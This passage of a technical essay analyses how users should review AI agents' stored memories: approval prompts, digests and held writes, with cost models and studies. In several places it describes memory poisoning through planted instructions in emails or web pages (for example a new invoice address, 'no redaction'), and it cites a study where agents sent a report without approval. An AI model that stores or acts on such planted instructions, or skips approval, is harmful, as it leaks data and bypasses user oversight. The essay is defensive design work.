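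Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a score of 0.64, and removed four of the five kinds of planted entries. A set of detectors that looked for suspicious wording scored only 0.036, since the planted entries read like ordinary facts. None of the automatic methods that preserved useful memories removed the fifth kind, in which a malicious instruction sat inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source. An example might be "Priya handles invoices at Acme and wants them sent to this new address". Deleting that line would also lose Priya's role, so Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. The tool can also preview its deletions and undo them.

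He designed both the software and the test, and 30 entries is a small sample. Source labels are also most useful against outsiders. The false audiobook preference came from the user's own conversation, which any such system would trust, so deleting by source would either leave it in place or also remove every other memory from that conversation.

Recorded sources are also often incomplete. When a memory's citations didn't support it, Liu and Zhao found the missing support in nearly 60% of cases by searching more of the earlier conversation. If software deletes only the memories that cite a rejected entry or remark, it will probably miss others that depend on it. It may also delete a good memory that cites only the bad source. In Liu and Zhao's tests, missing memories harmed later answers, as distorted ones did. Relying on a language model for the whole job is also risky, since the models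 they tested as checkers accepted between 59% and 89% of unsupported memories.

A safer method is to log which memories the agent had in its context during each piece of work. For their analysis, Wang and colleagues attach this information to every stored task and keep it even after someone deletes the memory. With such a log, a user who rejects the line about redaction can find the sessions in which an agent saw it, then check what the agent sent out and which memories it wrote in those sessions. If one of those memories is also bad, she can repeat the search for that memory.

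The log shows that an agent saw a memory, but not whether the memory changed anything. If an agent loads its whole store at the start of every session, an unreviewed memory may have influenced everything the agent wrote afterwards. This is manageable for Hermes, because its two files typically hold only 13 to 25 entries in total and the user can reread them all. But if an agent with a larger store writes nine memories a session, a user who reads the digest five sessions late would have another 45 memories to check.

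Deleting an entry also doesn't remove the same information from the current conversation. If the agent took the line about redaction from a planted instruction in an email, it can still read that email after the user rejects the memory. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, four models with access to the full conversation sent a report to a client without approval, although the user had never accepted the suggestion to skip approval. When a rejected memory could do serious harm, the user should also correct the agent explicitly or start a new session.

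A deleted memory may return even in a new session, because Hermes keeps past conversations in a searchable database and can find the information there and store it again. A background process that goes through old conversations to update memory could do the same. To prevent this, the software needs to keep a list of rejected memories and check each new write against it, including writes that reword a rejected memory.

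## Holding memories back until they are reviewed

Software that uses a digest can hold each proposed memory on a pending list until the user approves it. There is then no exposure window, and if she rejects a memory, she has no derived memories to track down. The agent can still use the conversation that a pending memory came from, as it can after a late rejection.

### How existing systems hold a memory

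By default, Hermes saves memories without requiring approval. A user who wants to check them first can turn on the write_approval setting. According to Nous Research, Hermes then shows an approval prompt in an interactive terminal each time the agent tries to store something while working on a request. On a messaging platform or in a script, Hermes stages the write instead, saving the proposal for the user to review later. It also stages writes from the background review that can follow a turn. The command "/memory pending" lists the staged writes and tags those from the background review. The user can approve or reject staged writes one by one or all together.

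One setting therefore makes Hermes prompt for approval when someone is at the keyboard and hold memories for a digest when nobody is. Unlike LangChain's scheduled agents, an unattended Hermes agent doesn't stall when it writes a memory.

A staged edit can go out of date while it waits. Suppose an entry lists who receives the weekly report, and the agent proposes removing one name. Before the user opens the list of pending edits, another session rewrites the entry. Hermes keeps a copy of the original entry, and if the stored text no longer matches it, Hermes does not apply the edit and leaves it on the pending list for the user to reject. When write_approval is off, Hermes still stages edits and deletions from the background review, but it saves new entries from that review directly to the store.

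Munirathinam's memorywire is a common format for memory operations that works with several existing memory systems. A program can flag a request to store a memory as needing approval. The software then saves the entry with a special value in the field that normally records the deletion time. Searches skip every entry with a value in that field, so the agent cannot find the memory until approval clears the field. The reviewer sees how the proposed memory differs from what is already stored, and can merge it with an existing entry or delete an older one that it replaces.

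The flag is off by default, so ordinary writes take effect immediately unless they match a policy rule. Munirathinam plans to let operators require approval by source, type or content without changing every program that writes memories.

The memorywire review screen also has an optional feature that learns from the reviewer. After a certain number of consistent decisions about one pattern of request, the software automatically allows matching requests and logs each one. Munirathinam doesn't fix the number. Less careful reviewers are more likely to trigger this automatic approval, because they let more bad entries through. Suppose the number is ten, one in ten entries of some pattern is bad, and the reviewer never rejects a good entry. If she catches every bad entry, the chance that she approves the first ten entries is 35% (0.9¹⁰). If she catches only 60% of the bad ones, the chance is 54%.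 If she catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is 87%.

Munirathinam has not yet tested the review screen with users. He plans a study with 10 to 20 people, mainly to measure whether reviewing takes less time than approving everything blindly. That is hard to achieve, and a time difference wouldn't show how many bad memories reviewers catch.

Augment Code, which makes a programming agent, asks users to review new memories at the end of the agent's turn. Before September 2025, users could check the agent's memories only by opening the raw memory file. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes the process that replaced this. When the agent drafts a memory, the summary of its turn shows a button labeled "1 Pending Memory", which is a negotiated interruption in McFarlane's terms. The button opens a review screen in the chat, where the user can approve, edit or discard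 the draft. The draft enters the workspace's long-term memory only if the user approves it.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents, can hold back a whole reorganised memory store for review. In a "dream", Claude reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a second store in which it has merged duplicates, replaced outdated entries and added patterns it found. This takes minutes to hours and never changes the original store. A developer can inspect the new store, correct individual entries, and then attach it to future sessions or delete it. This review is optional, since dreaming can also update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

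A dream shows the reviewer old and new memories together, which should help her find contradictions and gradual drift. But it doesn't hold back what agents write during their normal work for review. Those entries go straight into the original store, and any bad ones stay in use until someone corrects them or replaces the store. The dream also starts from a copy, so the new store will presumably lack anything the agents write to the original afterwards, and a slow review leaves more time for such entries to build up. The developer can keep them by attaching both stores, but then the old mistakes stay in use too.

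| System | Waits for approval | Goes live at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, default setting | Edits and deletions from the background review | All other writes |
| Hermes, write_approval on | All writes | None |
| memorywire | Requests with the flag, or that match a policy rule | All other writes, and patterns the software has learned to allow |
| Augment's Memory Review | Memories that the agent drafts | None described |
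| Claude's dreams, with review | The reorganised store | Agents' ordinary writes |

### What waiting costs

A user who asks for bullet points on Monday and doesn't open the review list will have to ask again on Tuesday. The agent can't see the pending memory, so it may propose the same one again, and by Friday the list could hold five versions of one preference.

The software could merge similar proposals, but it needs to do this carefully. MemberJunction's *Agent In-Flight Memory Writes* (2026), a design document for a platform with its own AI agents, describes a test in which the software mistook a correction for a duplicate. The new note told the agent never to use pie charts, only bar charts, while the older note said the opposite. The software dropped the new note and reinforced the old one. The developers then changed the rule so that a new note counts as a repeat only if it has the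 same wording as an older one.

Users may also think that the agent has forgotten what they told it. According to the Hermes documentation, the most common complaint about memory is that the agent said it would remember something but didn't have it in the next session. Usually the model never made the memory write, but the second thing Nous Research tells users to check is whether the write is still waiting for approval. It suggests listing the pending writes and then running "/memory approve all", which saves the missing memory along with everything else on the list. An agent that said "I've proposed this and it needs your approval" would prevent some of the confusion.

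Holding memories also gives people a poor reason to review them. A user who skips the digest notices no difference at first if memories are live, but if they are held, her agent keeps making mistakes she has already corrected. She then opens the list to release the memories she is missing rather than to look for bad ones.

The longer she waits, the more tempted she will be to approve everything. At nine memory writes a day, the list has 45 entries after a working week. Reviewing them at five to 60 seconds each would take between four and 45 minutes, while approving them all takes one command. Any bad memories would then enter the store with her approval, and she would have less reason to suspect them later.

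### What happens to entries nobody reviews

The software needs a rule for memories that the user never reviews. It can discard them after a deadline, keep them pending indefinitely, or let them take effect without review.

Suppose an agent proposes nine memories in each of three sessions, and one in nine is bad. The user ignores the first two lists and opens the third. She catches 45% of the bad memories she reads and never rejects a good one. If the software discards each unread list or puts it into use when the next one arrives, she sees only the nine entries in the third list. If unread entries stay pending, she sees all 27.

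| Rule for unreviewed entries | Good memories stored, out of 24 | Bad memories stored, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| They expire | 8 | 0.55 |
| They stay pending, and she reads all 27 | 24 | 1.65 |
| They stay pending, and she approves all 27 unread | 24 | 3 |
| They go live | 24 | 2.55 |

Expiry lets in the fewest bad memories, but only because it lets in fewer memories overall. About 6% of the stored entries are bad under expiry, the same share as when she reads the full list. Keeping entries pending gives the best result if she reads all of them and the worst if she doesn't.

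Letting an unreviewed memory expire does little harm when the information is likely to come up again. A user who wants bullet points will ask for them again, and the agent can then propose the memory again. A fact that she mentions only once, such as a customer's change of address, could be lost for good. A user who returns from a two-week holiday might also find that an agent that runs overnight has kept nothing from those nights. A list of recently expired entries would let her recover the useful ones.

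Nous Research describes no time limit for staged writes in Hermes, so the writes apparently wait until the user decides. Neither Augment Code's announcement of Memory Review nor its release note from the same day, *Agent Memory Review* (2025), specifies what happens to drafts that nobody opens.

If entries go live after a deadline, the user has until then to object. This suits someone who reads most of her digests and doesn't want one busy day to keep useful memories from the agent. But it offers little protection against an attacker, whose planted instruction takes effect as soon as she misses the deadline. The exposure window runs from then until someone reviews the entry.

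In MemberJunction's design, an agent's note takes effect immediately with the status "provisional" and disappears after seven days unless an automated memory manager confirms it. The confirmation process runs roughly every 15 minutes and doesn't require a person. While a note is provisional, it outranks established notes on the same topic. The developers reasoned that if a user has just said she loves blue charts, a months-old preference for red ones shouldn't take precedence.

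The developers accepted that an unchecked note can briefly override a checked one, and added limits to contain the damage. Agents can write only a few notes per run, the notes can't apply to the whole company, and they have to be preferences or background facts, not instructions. This last limit may be easy to get around, because the agent chooses the category. For example, "User prefers customer notes without redaction" is worded as a preference but works as an instruction. The document dates from June 2026, when the developers were still building the system, and gives no figures for how many bad notes get through.

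The same rule could work with a person in place of the automated manager. Good memories would help at once, and bad ones would not accumulate even if the user never opened the digest. But a bad memory could still do a lot of damage in seven days.

### Reviewing code before or after a commit

Programmers have long argued over a similar choice, whether to review a change to a project's code before or after it enters the version that everyone shares. *Automatic Patch Linkage Detection in Code Review* (2021) explains that projects which review afterwards let trusted developers add their changes to the shared version first. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), Apache, a major software project, started this way, but most projects have since moved to reviewing first. The paper also describes frequent complaints, mainly from teams of experienced engineers, that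 reviewing first is slow.

Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, used a computer model of a software team to compare reviewing code before it was committed with reviewing it afterwards. They varied conditions such as the team's size and skill, ran the model for three simulated years, and measured how much work the team finished, how many faults customers found, and how long each feature took from start to delivery. In many situations, the timing of the review made no practical difference.

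When the order of review and commit made a difference, reviewing after the commit tended to give better quality, because other developers started using the new code early and found its faults. Small teams also got more done this way, while large or unskilled teams did better with review first. Reviewing first could delay delivery when other tasks had to wait for the reviewed code. Baum and colleagues advise teams with an established process against switching unless they have a specific problem, such as slow delivery or faults that keep disrupting other developers.

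Tobias B. (2016), one of the model's creators, writes in *Timeline for Review before or after code commit, which is better?* that they could check the model against real projects only to a very limited degree, because nobody had measured many of the inputs. They relied mainly on feedback from practitioners, two of whom went through the model in detail.

Some of this applies to memories. If a preference for bullet points takes effect immediately, the user can see from the next summary that it is too broad, whereas she can judge a held preference only by its wording. But bad code often fails visibly, while a summary that leaves out a disagreement may look fine. The comparison is closer for delays, because later sessions depend on a held memory much as later programming tasks depend on code in review. Holding memories is therefore most disruptive when an agent starts a new session soon after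 the last one. Another difference is that a software team usually assigns someone to review the code, while a memory list may have only one possible reader, who is free to ignore it.

The idea of trusted developers is useful too, if trust depends on where a memory came from instead of who wrote the code. A line based on something the user typed could go live immediately, while a line based on a stranger's email would wait for review. Like deleting by source, this wouldn't catch suggestions that the user ignored in her own conversations.

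### Asking first or reporting afterwards on phones

Phone designers faced a similar decision about what apps may do without asking. When Felt, Egelman and colleagues wrote *How to Ask for Permission* (2012), Android asked users to accept a list of permissions before installing an app, and iPhones asked about two permissions while the app was running. The researchers argued that designers should choose the method separately for each permission.

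They first consider whether the user could easily undo the action and whether abuse would be merely annoying. If either is true, the phone should allow the action without asking and make it easy to trace. For example, the wallpaper settings could show which app last changed the picture and offer to change it back. For other actions, the phone should build the decision into what the user is already doing where it can. For example, it could show her new calendar events to edit before an app adds them. If neither approach works, the phone should show a separate permission box. A warning at installation is the last resort, for actions that have to work when the user isn't there to approve them.

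Felt and colleagues applied this procedure to 83 phone permissions, after surveying 3,115 smartphone users about which kinds of abuse they would consider minor. The phone could grant 55% of the permissions automatically and handle 23% as part of the user's task. Another 16% needed a permission box and 6% a warning at installation. Across 20 popular free iPhone apps, this would produce an average of one permission box for every four apps. Felt and colleagues estimated how many interruptions the procedure would avoid, but didn't test whether users would notice abuse afterwards and undo it.

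When the procedure is applied to memories, "undo" should mean that the user can reverse what the agent does because of a memory. Deleting the memory from the store is always easy, so if that were enough, every memory could go live before review.

| Proposed memory | Likely result if it is wrong | Treatment before review |
|---|---|---|
| "User prefers bullet points" | A summary to redo | Live |
| "The test results are in the archive folder" | A few minutes of searching in the wrong place | Live |
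| "Customer meetings need no redaction" | Confidential figures reach outsiders | Held |
| "Book campsites as soon as they become available" | A non-refundable deposit | Held |
| A line based on a stranger's email or web page | Whatever the writer intended | Held |

Felt and colleagues also say that automatic permission may be unsuitable when many people have a motive to abuse it, and the last row follows from this. A stranger gains nothing from a user's date format, but may gain a lot if the user's agent remembers a new address for invoices.

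Sorting memories this way also keeps the pending list short. If only one of the nine daily memories needs holding, a user who skips the list for a working week comes back to five entries instead of 45. She can read five properly, and the other 40 memories have been in use all week. This works only if the software sorts memories correctly, and an agent tricked by a planted instruction shouldn't decide whether that instruction is harmless. Gradual drift could also get through as a series of minor preferences, so the digest should still include the memories that weren't held.

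## Calculating which design costs less

A digest takes less of the user's attention but can leave a bad memory in use for longer. Comparing these effects requires a common unit, and the user's time is the most convenient. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel did something similar for email in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013, first published in 1999). Their method estimates the harm of interrupting the user now, given what she seems to be doing. It also estimates the harm of waiting, which is the rate at which the message loses value multiplied by the time until she would have checked her inbox anyway. The software sends an alert if waiting would do more harm. When one alert covers several messages, their values add up, and the harm of the interruption depends on how many there are.

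The calculation for memory review also has to include detection rates, because someone can read a bad memory and still approve it. Horvitz and colleagues didn't need them because they could treat an email as dealt with once the user had read it.

Every value in this table is an assumption:

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Memory writes in a three-hour session | 12 |
| h | Time to decide on a prompt | 10 s |
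| r | Time lost to the interruption, apart from deciding | 60 s |
| F | Time to open a digest, however long it is | 120 s |
| k | Time to recall and decide on one entry in a digest | 15 s |
| p | Share of writes that are bad | 5% |
| u | Times the agent uses a memory per hour of work | 2 |
| W | Mean exposure window | 1.5 h |
| M | Working time for which a bad memory stays in use if the reviewer misses it | 100 h |
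| d₁ | Detection rate with prompts | 30% |
| d₂ | Detection rate with a digest | 30% |

The values of r and F are above the earlier ranges of 4 to 45 seconds for r and 5 to 60 seconds for F. They represent a user who gets sidetracked after about one prompt in ten, and F includes one such interruption when the digest arrives. The sensitivity table below also shows results for lower values.

The count n should include every change that needs approval. Munirathinam's memorywire, for example, sends additions, deletions and merges to the reviewer, but not searches or routine expiry.

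### The attention each design takes

Prompts cost n(h + r), which is 12 × 70 = 840 seconds. A digest costs F + nk, which is 120 + 12 × 15 = 300 seconds. The digest saves 540 seconds, or nine minutes per session. It takes less time than prompts when

n > F / (h + r − k)

With these values the right-hand side is 2.2, so the digest is cheaper from the third write on.

Solving the same formula for r with 12 writes gives a threshold of 15 seconds. The digest saves time only if each interruption adds more than that to the time spent on the decision. The threshold is well within the earlier range, so a user who recovers quickly may lose time by switching to a digest.

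Measuring h and r separately is useful because some requests involve only one of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and sometimes need information from her. The model assigns one penalty for notifying her, another for the time she takes to answer, and a third for every period a task remains unfinished. An agent can keep working while its question waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. In that case, she has been interrupted but doesn't have to answer. A memory prompt could work the same way if the agent revises the entry before she responds.

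The third charge matters if the agent halts at each prompt. At the average response time of two and a half minutes estimated earlier from instant messages, 12 prompts would leave it idle for half an hour. If the user values an hour of the agent's time at six minutes of her own, the idle time adds the equivalent of three minutes to the 14 she spends on the prompts. With several agents, adding up the time for each prompt isn't enough, because each question also delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each task separately is always optimal.

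### Counting bad uses

A bad use is an occasion when the agent acts on a bad memory. In the example, the agent writes np = 0.6 bad memories per session. If nobody caught them, it would use each one uM = 200 times, for a total of 120 bad uses.

With prompts, the reviewer catches a share d₁ of the bad memories before the agent can use them. The rest stay in use for their full lifetime:

bad uses with prompts = npuM(1 − d₁)

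With a live digest, the agent has already used a caught memory uW times on average, and it uses a missed one uM times. Weighting these by d₂ and 1 − d₂ gives

bad uses with a live digest = npu[M − d₂(M − W)]

A held digest has no window, but the agent has to do without the good memories for W hours:

bad uses with a held digest = npuM(1 − d₂)

good uses lost = n(1 − p)uW

| | Attention | Bad uses | Good uses lost |
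|---|---|---|---|
| Per-write prompts | 840 s | 84 | 0 |
| Live digest | 300 s | 84.54 | 0 |
| Held digest | 300 s | 84 | 34 |

Nearly all the bad uses come from memories that the reviewer missed, and the exposure window adds only about half a bad use. The figure of 34 lost uses is more realistic when other sessions share the store, because the current session still has the original conversation.

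### How much a bad use can cost before prompts are better

The live digest saves 540 seconds and adds 0.54 bad uses. It is therefore worth having as long as a bad use costs less than 540 / 0.54 = 1,000 seconds on average to repair, or about 17 minutes. When both designs have the same detection rate d, the general formula is

break-even repair time = [n(h + r − k) − F] / (npudW)

If reviewers catch every bad memory, the digest adds 1.8 bad uses and the limit falls to five minutes. If they catch only 13.6% in both designs, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the limit rises to 37 minutes. Careless review makes the digest look better because asking early helps little if the reviewer will approve the memory anyway. M drops out of the formula because a missed memory does the same harm in either design.

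In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) calculate a similar break-even value for agents that ask users clarifying questions. They subtract the cost of the user's attention from the agent's task score, and find the value of attention at which two ways of asking come out equal. In their customer-service tests, limiting agents to between one and three questions lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 44.7 and the attention cost from 29.5 to 13.7, both on scales of 0 to 100. Based on these averages, limiting questions is worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than about 0.3 points of task score to reduce attention cost by one point.

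The users in those tests were simulated and the questions weren't about memories, but the measure of user effort suggests a way to refine h. It counts a question that is hard to read, or that the agent could have answered itself, as up to three times as much effort as a clear and necessary one. When human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with the measure about which took more effort 75% of the time, excluding ties. A vaguely worded memory will probably also take longer to judge than a clear one, so a single average for h may hide a wide range.

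### When the detection rates differ

A live digest leads to fewer bad uses than prompts when

d₂ / d₁ > M / (M − W)

In the example, the right-hand side is 100 / 98.5, or 1.015. If reviewers catch 30% of bad memories in prompts, they need to catch only 30.5% in the digest to make up for the window. Each additional percentage point of detection prevents about 1.2 bad uses, more than twice as many as the window adds.

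The detection rates suggested earlier differ by far more than a percentage point. Suppose the user catches 10% when memory prompts appear among dozens of similar ones, and 40% when she reads a short digest properly. Prompts then lead to 108 bad uses and the digest to 73, so the digest takes less review time and also leads to fewer bad uses. Suppose instead that she catches 45% with a few well-timed prompts and 10% in a long digest with an "approve all" button. The digest then leads to 42 more bad uses than prompts do, and it saves time overall only if each of these takes less than 13 seconds to repair.

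The window matters more for short-lived memories. If a bad memory would stay in use for ten hours, the digest has to catch 18% more bad memories than prompts do. If it would last three hours, the digest has to catch twice as many.

### Holding memories or letting them go live

With a digest, the choice between live and held memories depends on how a bad use compares with a good one. Holding prevents npud₂W bad uses and loses n(1 − p)uW good ones, so it pays when

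cost of a bad use / value of a good use > (1 − p) / (pd₂)

In the example, this ratio is 63. If a good memory saves the user ten seconds each time the agent uses it, a bad use has to waste more than about ten and a half minutes to justify holding every memory for approval. The length of the window and the rate of use don't affect the ratio, because they change the harm and the benefit by the same factor.

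The ratio depends heavily on the share of bad memories. It falls to 5 if 40% of the writes are bad, so it makes sense to hold memories from unreliable sources for approval even when the possible damage is modest.

### How sensitive the result is

The next table changes one or two inputs at a time and keeps detection at 30% in both designs. The last column gives the repair time below which a live digest costs less than prompts.

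| Change | Attention saved | Extra bad uses | Break-even repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 s | 0.54 | 17 min |
| Four writes instead of 12 | 100 s | 0.18 | 9 min |
| r = 20 s | 60 s | 0.54 | 2 min |
| r = 20 s and F = 30 s | 150 s | 0.54 | 5 min |
| 40% of writes bad | 540 s | 4.32 | 2 min |
| One use every five hours | 540 s | 0.05 | 2 h 47 min |
| Digest read one session late (W = 4.5 h) | 540 s | 1.62 | 6 min |

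The cost of an interruption is one of the least certain inputs, and it varies between people. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a survey by Rosenthal and colleagues in which some phone users didn't mind interruptions at work, while others found them very disruptive. A company-wide average may therefore be wrong for most employees.

Users can also supply the figure themselves. *Coordinates* (2013) describes software that let people put a dollar value on interruptions at different levels of interruptibility, with default values for free periods at different times of day. The software then calculated an average weighted by how likely each situation was. The same method works for r. If a user is absorbed in other work for 40% of her prompts, at 60 seconds each, and waiting for the agent for the other 60%, at two seconds each, r averages about 25 seconds. The digest then saves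 only two minutes per session, and the break-even repair time falls to just under four minutes.

The assumed 5% of bad writes could be far too low when software extracts memories automatically. *HaluMem* (2025) tested memory systems on long, invented conversations between 20 users and an assistant. All five systems whose stored entries could be scored were less than 62% accurate. To make the test difficult, the assistant sometimes mentioned false information that the user never confirmed. A language model graded the entries and gave half marks to partly correct ones. Accuracy was between 82% and 92% among the entries that matched something worth remembering, which means much of the inaccuracy came from entries that the systems shouldn't have stored at all.

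The same test gives an idea of how many writes to expect. One system, Mem0, extracted 16,291 entries from fewer than 1,400 conversations, or about 12 per conversation, and another, MemOS, extracted more than 50. At that rate the user would spend about an hour on prompts or 15 minutes on a digest after every session, and few people would do either. The developer would have to reduce the number of writes before choosing how to review them.

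### How often to open a digest

A digest doesn't have to cover exactly one session. Opening it more often shortens the exposure window but incurs the cost F more times. Suppose the agent makes w writes per hour, a bad use costs c seconds, and the user reads a digest after every T hours of agent work. Per hour, she spends F / T seconds opening digests, and the window costs her wpud₂cT / 2 seconds in repairs. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which gives

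T = √(2F / (wpud₂c))

Stock managers use the same kind of calculation to decide how much to order at a time. With four writes an hour and the other values as before, the best interval is almost six hours if a bad use wastes a minute, two and a half hours if it wastes five minutes, and 45 minutes if it wastes an hour. A rough guess for c is good enough because, with the square root, a guess four times too high only halves the interval.

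### Where the averages mislead

An average repair time can combine memories that need different treatment. Suppose 49 out of 50 bad uses take ten seconds to fix, and the fiftieth sends a confidential file to the wrong company and takes ten hours to deal with. The average is about 12 minutes, below the 17-minute limit, so under the formula a live digest is better for every memory. But the user would do better to hold for approval any memory that could lead to the leak. If the leak can't be undone, the ten hours covers only the time she spends on the consequences and leaves out the damage itself.

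The formula also assumes that the agent uses a memory at a steady rate. An agent often stores something because it is relevant to the current work, so it may use the new memory heavily at first and rarely afterwards. Suppose it uses a bad memory ten times before the digest and would use it only ten more times afterwards. The digest then adds 1.8 bad uses at a detection rate of 30%, and the break-even repair time falls from 17 minutes to five. The digest would have to catch twice as many bad memories as prompts do to lead to fewer bad uses. Anyone with usage logs can count the uses before and after review and substitute those counts for uW and uM.

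The most damaging assumption is that the user reads the digest. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly work with coding agents. Eleven rarely looked at individual memories, and ten typically checked the memory only when something had gone wrong. One developer opened his agent's memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. If a user opens one digest in three and catches 30% of the bad memories in it, d₂ is 10%. The live digest then leads to 24 more bad uses than prompts do, and it is the better choice only if each bad use takes less than about half a minute to repair. If the memories are held and she never opens the digest, the agent uses no bad memories, but it also loses all 2,280 uses of good ones.

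The opposite case is a user who is already waiting for the agent. With r near zero, 12 prompts take her 120 seconds and the digest still takes 300, so prompts save three minutes and leave no exposure window. Software can create this situation by choosing when to ask. MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues' memory system, shows the developer proposed memories just after she sends a request and before the agent starts on it. She is at the keyboard and has no interrupted work to resume, and nothing enters the store without her approval.

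Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people who built two small web applications with an agent. One group used MemoSync, another had automatic memory without review, and the third shared a memory file with the agent. After each session, participants rated how closely the stored entries matched what they wanted the agent to remember. The average score was 88% with MemoSync, 78% with automatic memory and 66% with the shared file. MemoSync users checked and changed memories much more often but didn't report a higher workload.

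This supports the idea that well-timed review feels like little effort, though a workload rating doesn't measure how long the review takes. MemoSync also let people choose which memories the agent would use for each request and showed them how it had used them, so the review screen may not be the only reason for the result. And the participants were paid to complete assigned tasks, so they had less reason to skip a review than people hurrying to finish their own work.

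### The example for a store loaded at the start of a session

Hermes Agent loads its store only when a session starts, and according to Nous Research, a new entry doesn't reach other sessions that are already running. If a single user reads the digest before she starts the next session, W is effectively zero. The live digest then leads to 84 bad uses, the same number as prompts, and saves her nine minutes. Holding the memories would make no difference. There is one small exception, because the memory tool's responses show the store's current contents and the agent could see a new entry when it next edits its memory.

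If she reads the digest one three-hour session late, W is three hours. At a detection rate of 30%, the live digest adds 1.08 bad uses, and the break-even repair time is about eight minutes. With perfect detection, the break-even time is two and a half minutes.

However, a store this small can't take in 12 new entries per session and keep each one for 100 hours. The average number of entries in a store equals the number added per session multiplied by the number of sessions each one lasts. Hermes's two files hold 13 to 25 entries, so with 12 new ones per session, each lasts at most about two sessions, or six hours. A bad memory then does much less harm in total, but if the user reads the digest a session late, half of the memory's time in the store has already passed. The digest would have to catch twice as many bad memories as the prompts do to result in fewer bad uses.

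If entries last 100 hours, or about 33 sessions, the store has room for less than one new entry per session. A prompt for one entry takes 70 seconds and a digest with one entry takes 135, so the prompt is better for the user. She could instead read a digest every ten sessions, with about seven entries in it. That would save her around four and a half minutes of reviewing over those ten sessions, but the mean window would grow to 13.5 hours, and the digest would save time overall only if a bad use took less than about a minute and a half to repair. These figures assume that each write adds an entry. An agent that mostly revises existing entries can make many more writes without filling the store, and the digest then regains some of its advantage.

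## Setting up the review and checking that it works

Setting up a review involves seven steps, roughly in this order:

1. Log two weeks of memory writes.
2. Find out when the agent reads its store.
3. Decide which memories go live before review.
4. Choose when to ask.
5. Design the screens.
6. Set a rule for entries that nobody reviews.
7. Test the result.

### Logging writes and finding out when the agent reads them

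For each write, the log should record the exact text, the time, the remark or document it came from, whether the store is private or shared, and whether the user was working in another program. It should also record every later change to the entry and every time the agent loads it. The approval setting should stay as it is during these two weeks, so that the logging doesn't increase the number of unreviewed memories.

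The log provides several inputs for the cost calculation, such as the number of writes per session and how often the agent uses an entry. It doesn't show how many of the writes are bad, so users have to label a random sample of their own entries. If they find five bad ones in 100, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but it can still distinguish a store with 5% bad entries from one with 40%.

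A product's documentation may not explain when a running session picks up a new entry. To find out, a developer can type a harmless line into the store, such as "the test word for this project is marmalade", and then ask for the test word in the current session, in another session that was already open, and in a new one. The line has to be typed in by hand because the agent could repeat a word it had seen in conversation. The agent may also open the memory file to look for the answer, and the developer can check for this in the log of its tool calls. The developer should repeat the test after the software has compressed a long conversation.

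### Which writes to ask about at once

The choice between live and held memories depended on whether the user could undo what the agent does because of them. A mixed design uses a similar rule to decide when to ask the user about a write. The software asks immediately about the few writes that could lead to an irreversible act or reach other people, and puts the rest in a digest.

Holding those few memories would be enough to prevent harm before review. The main reason to ask the user at once is that she still knows whether she meant one meeting or all of them. She or colleagues who share the store may also need the memory before she reads the digest.

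The extra time is small. In the earlier example with 12 writes per session, one prompt and a digest of the other 11 entries would take 355 seconds, compared with 300 for a digest alone and 840 for 12 prompts. The prompt can also wait until the end of the agent's turn, because the software holds the memory and the agent can carry on without it. If the user doesn't answer, the software can move the entry to the top of the next digest.

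Developers' stated preferences give this division some support. All 12 developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed before building MemoSync wanted the agent to ask before it stored anything. Nine developers later used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, and some wanted fewer confirmations. One said that when he stated a preference for a naming style, the software should just store it. These were a few people's opinions, and the agent can store even an explicit preference with too broad a scope, so such preferences should still appear in the digest.

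The software needs a way to sort the writes, and the agent shouldn't do this alone. A few fixed rules cover most cases. The software prompts the user for every write to a shared store and every write about payments, sending messages, deleting files, access rights or confidentiality. It holds any other memory based on outside text until the digest. A separate language model can sort the rest and send doubtful cases to the user.

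A team can use the two weeks of logs to count how many prompts these rules would have produced. If there are more than one or two per session, the rules are probably too broad, and users will start to answer the prompts out of habit. Some risky memories will still get past the rules because of how they are worded, so the agent should also need approval before taking any irreversible action.

### What a prompt should show

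*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, an experiment on approving agents' actions, suggests that the contents of an approval prompt matter a great deal. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half of the proposed actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that contained the raw invoice data.

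| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full history in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

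Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain, because only 20 people used each screen and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Participants also saw far more bad requests than most users would, which probably made them more suspicious.

The fullest screen took twice as long as the shortest one. One such prompt would take about half a minute, so twelve in a session would take more than six minutes. This is another reason to prompt only for the few writes that matter most.

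A memory prompt can show the same kinds of information:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact text to store | "Customer meetings need no redaction." |
| Scope | All customer meetings, shared with five colleagues |
| Source | Your message at 14:10: "No need to redact this one, they've published the figures already." |
| Current entry | "Redact sensitive information from customer meetings." |
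| Effect | The agent would stop redacting the notes of every customer meeting. |
| Buttons | Approve, Edit, Reject, Later |

In this example, "this one" in the source contradicts the scope in the line above. A prompt that showed only the proposed text would have hidden the mistake. Reviewers also need to see the current entry, because approving the new line would remove a safeguard. Munirathinam's memorywire shows reviewers this comparison too.

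The line about the effect is the riskiest part because software writes it and could get it wrong. If the line sounds confident but is wrong, the user might approve a bad memory, so the source should always be visible beside it.

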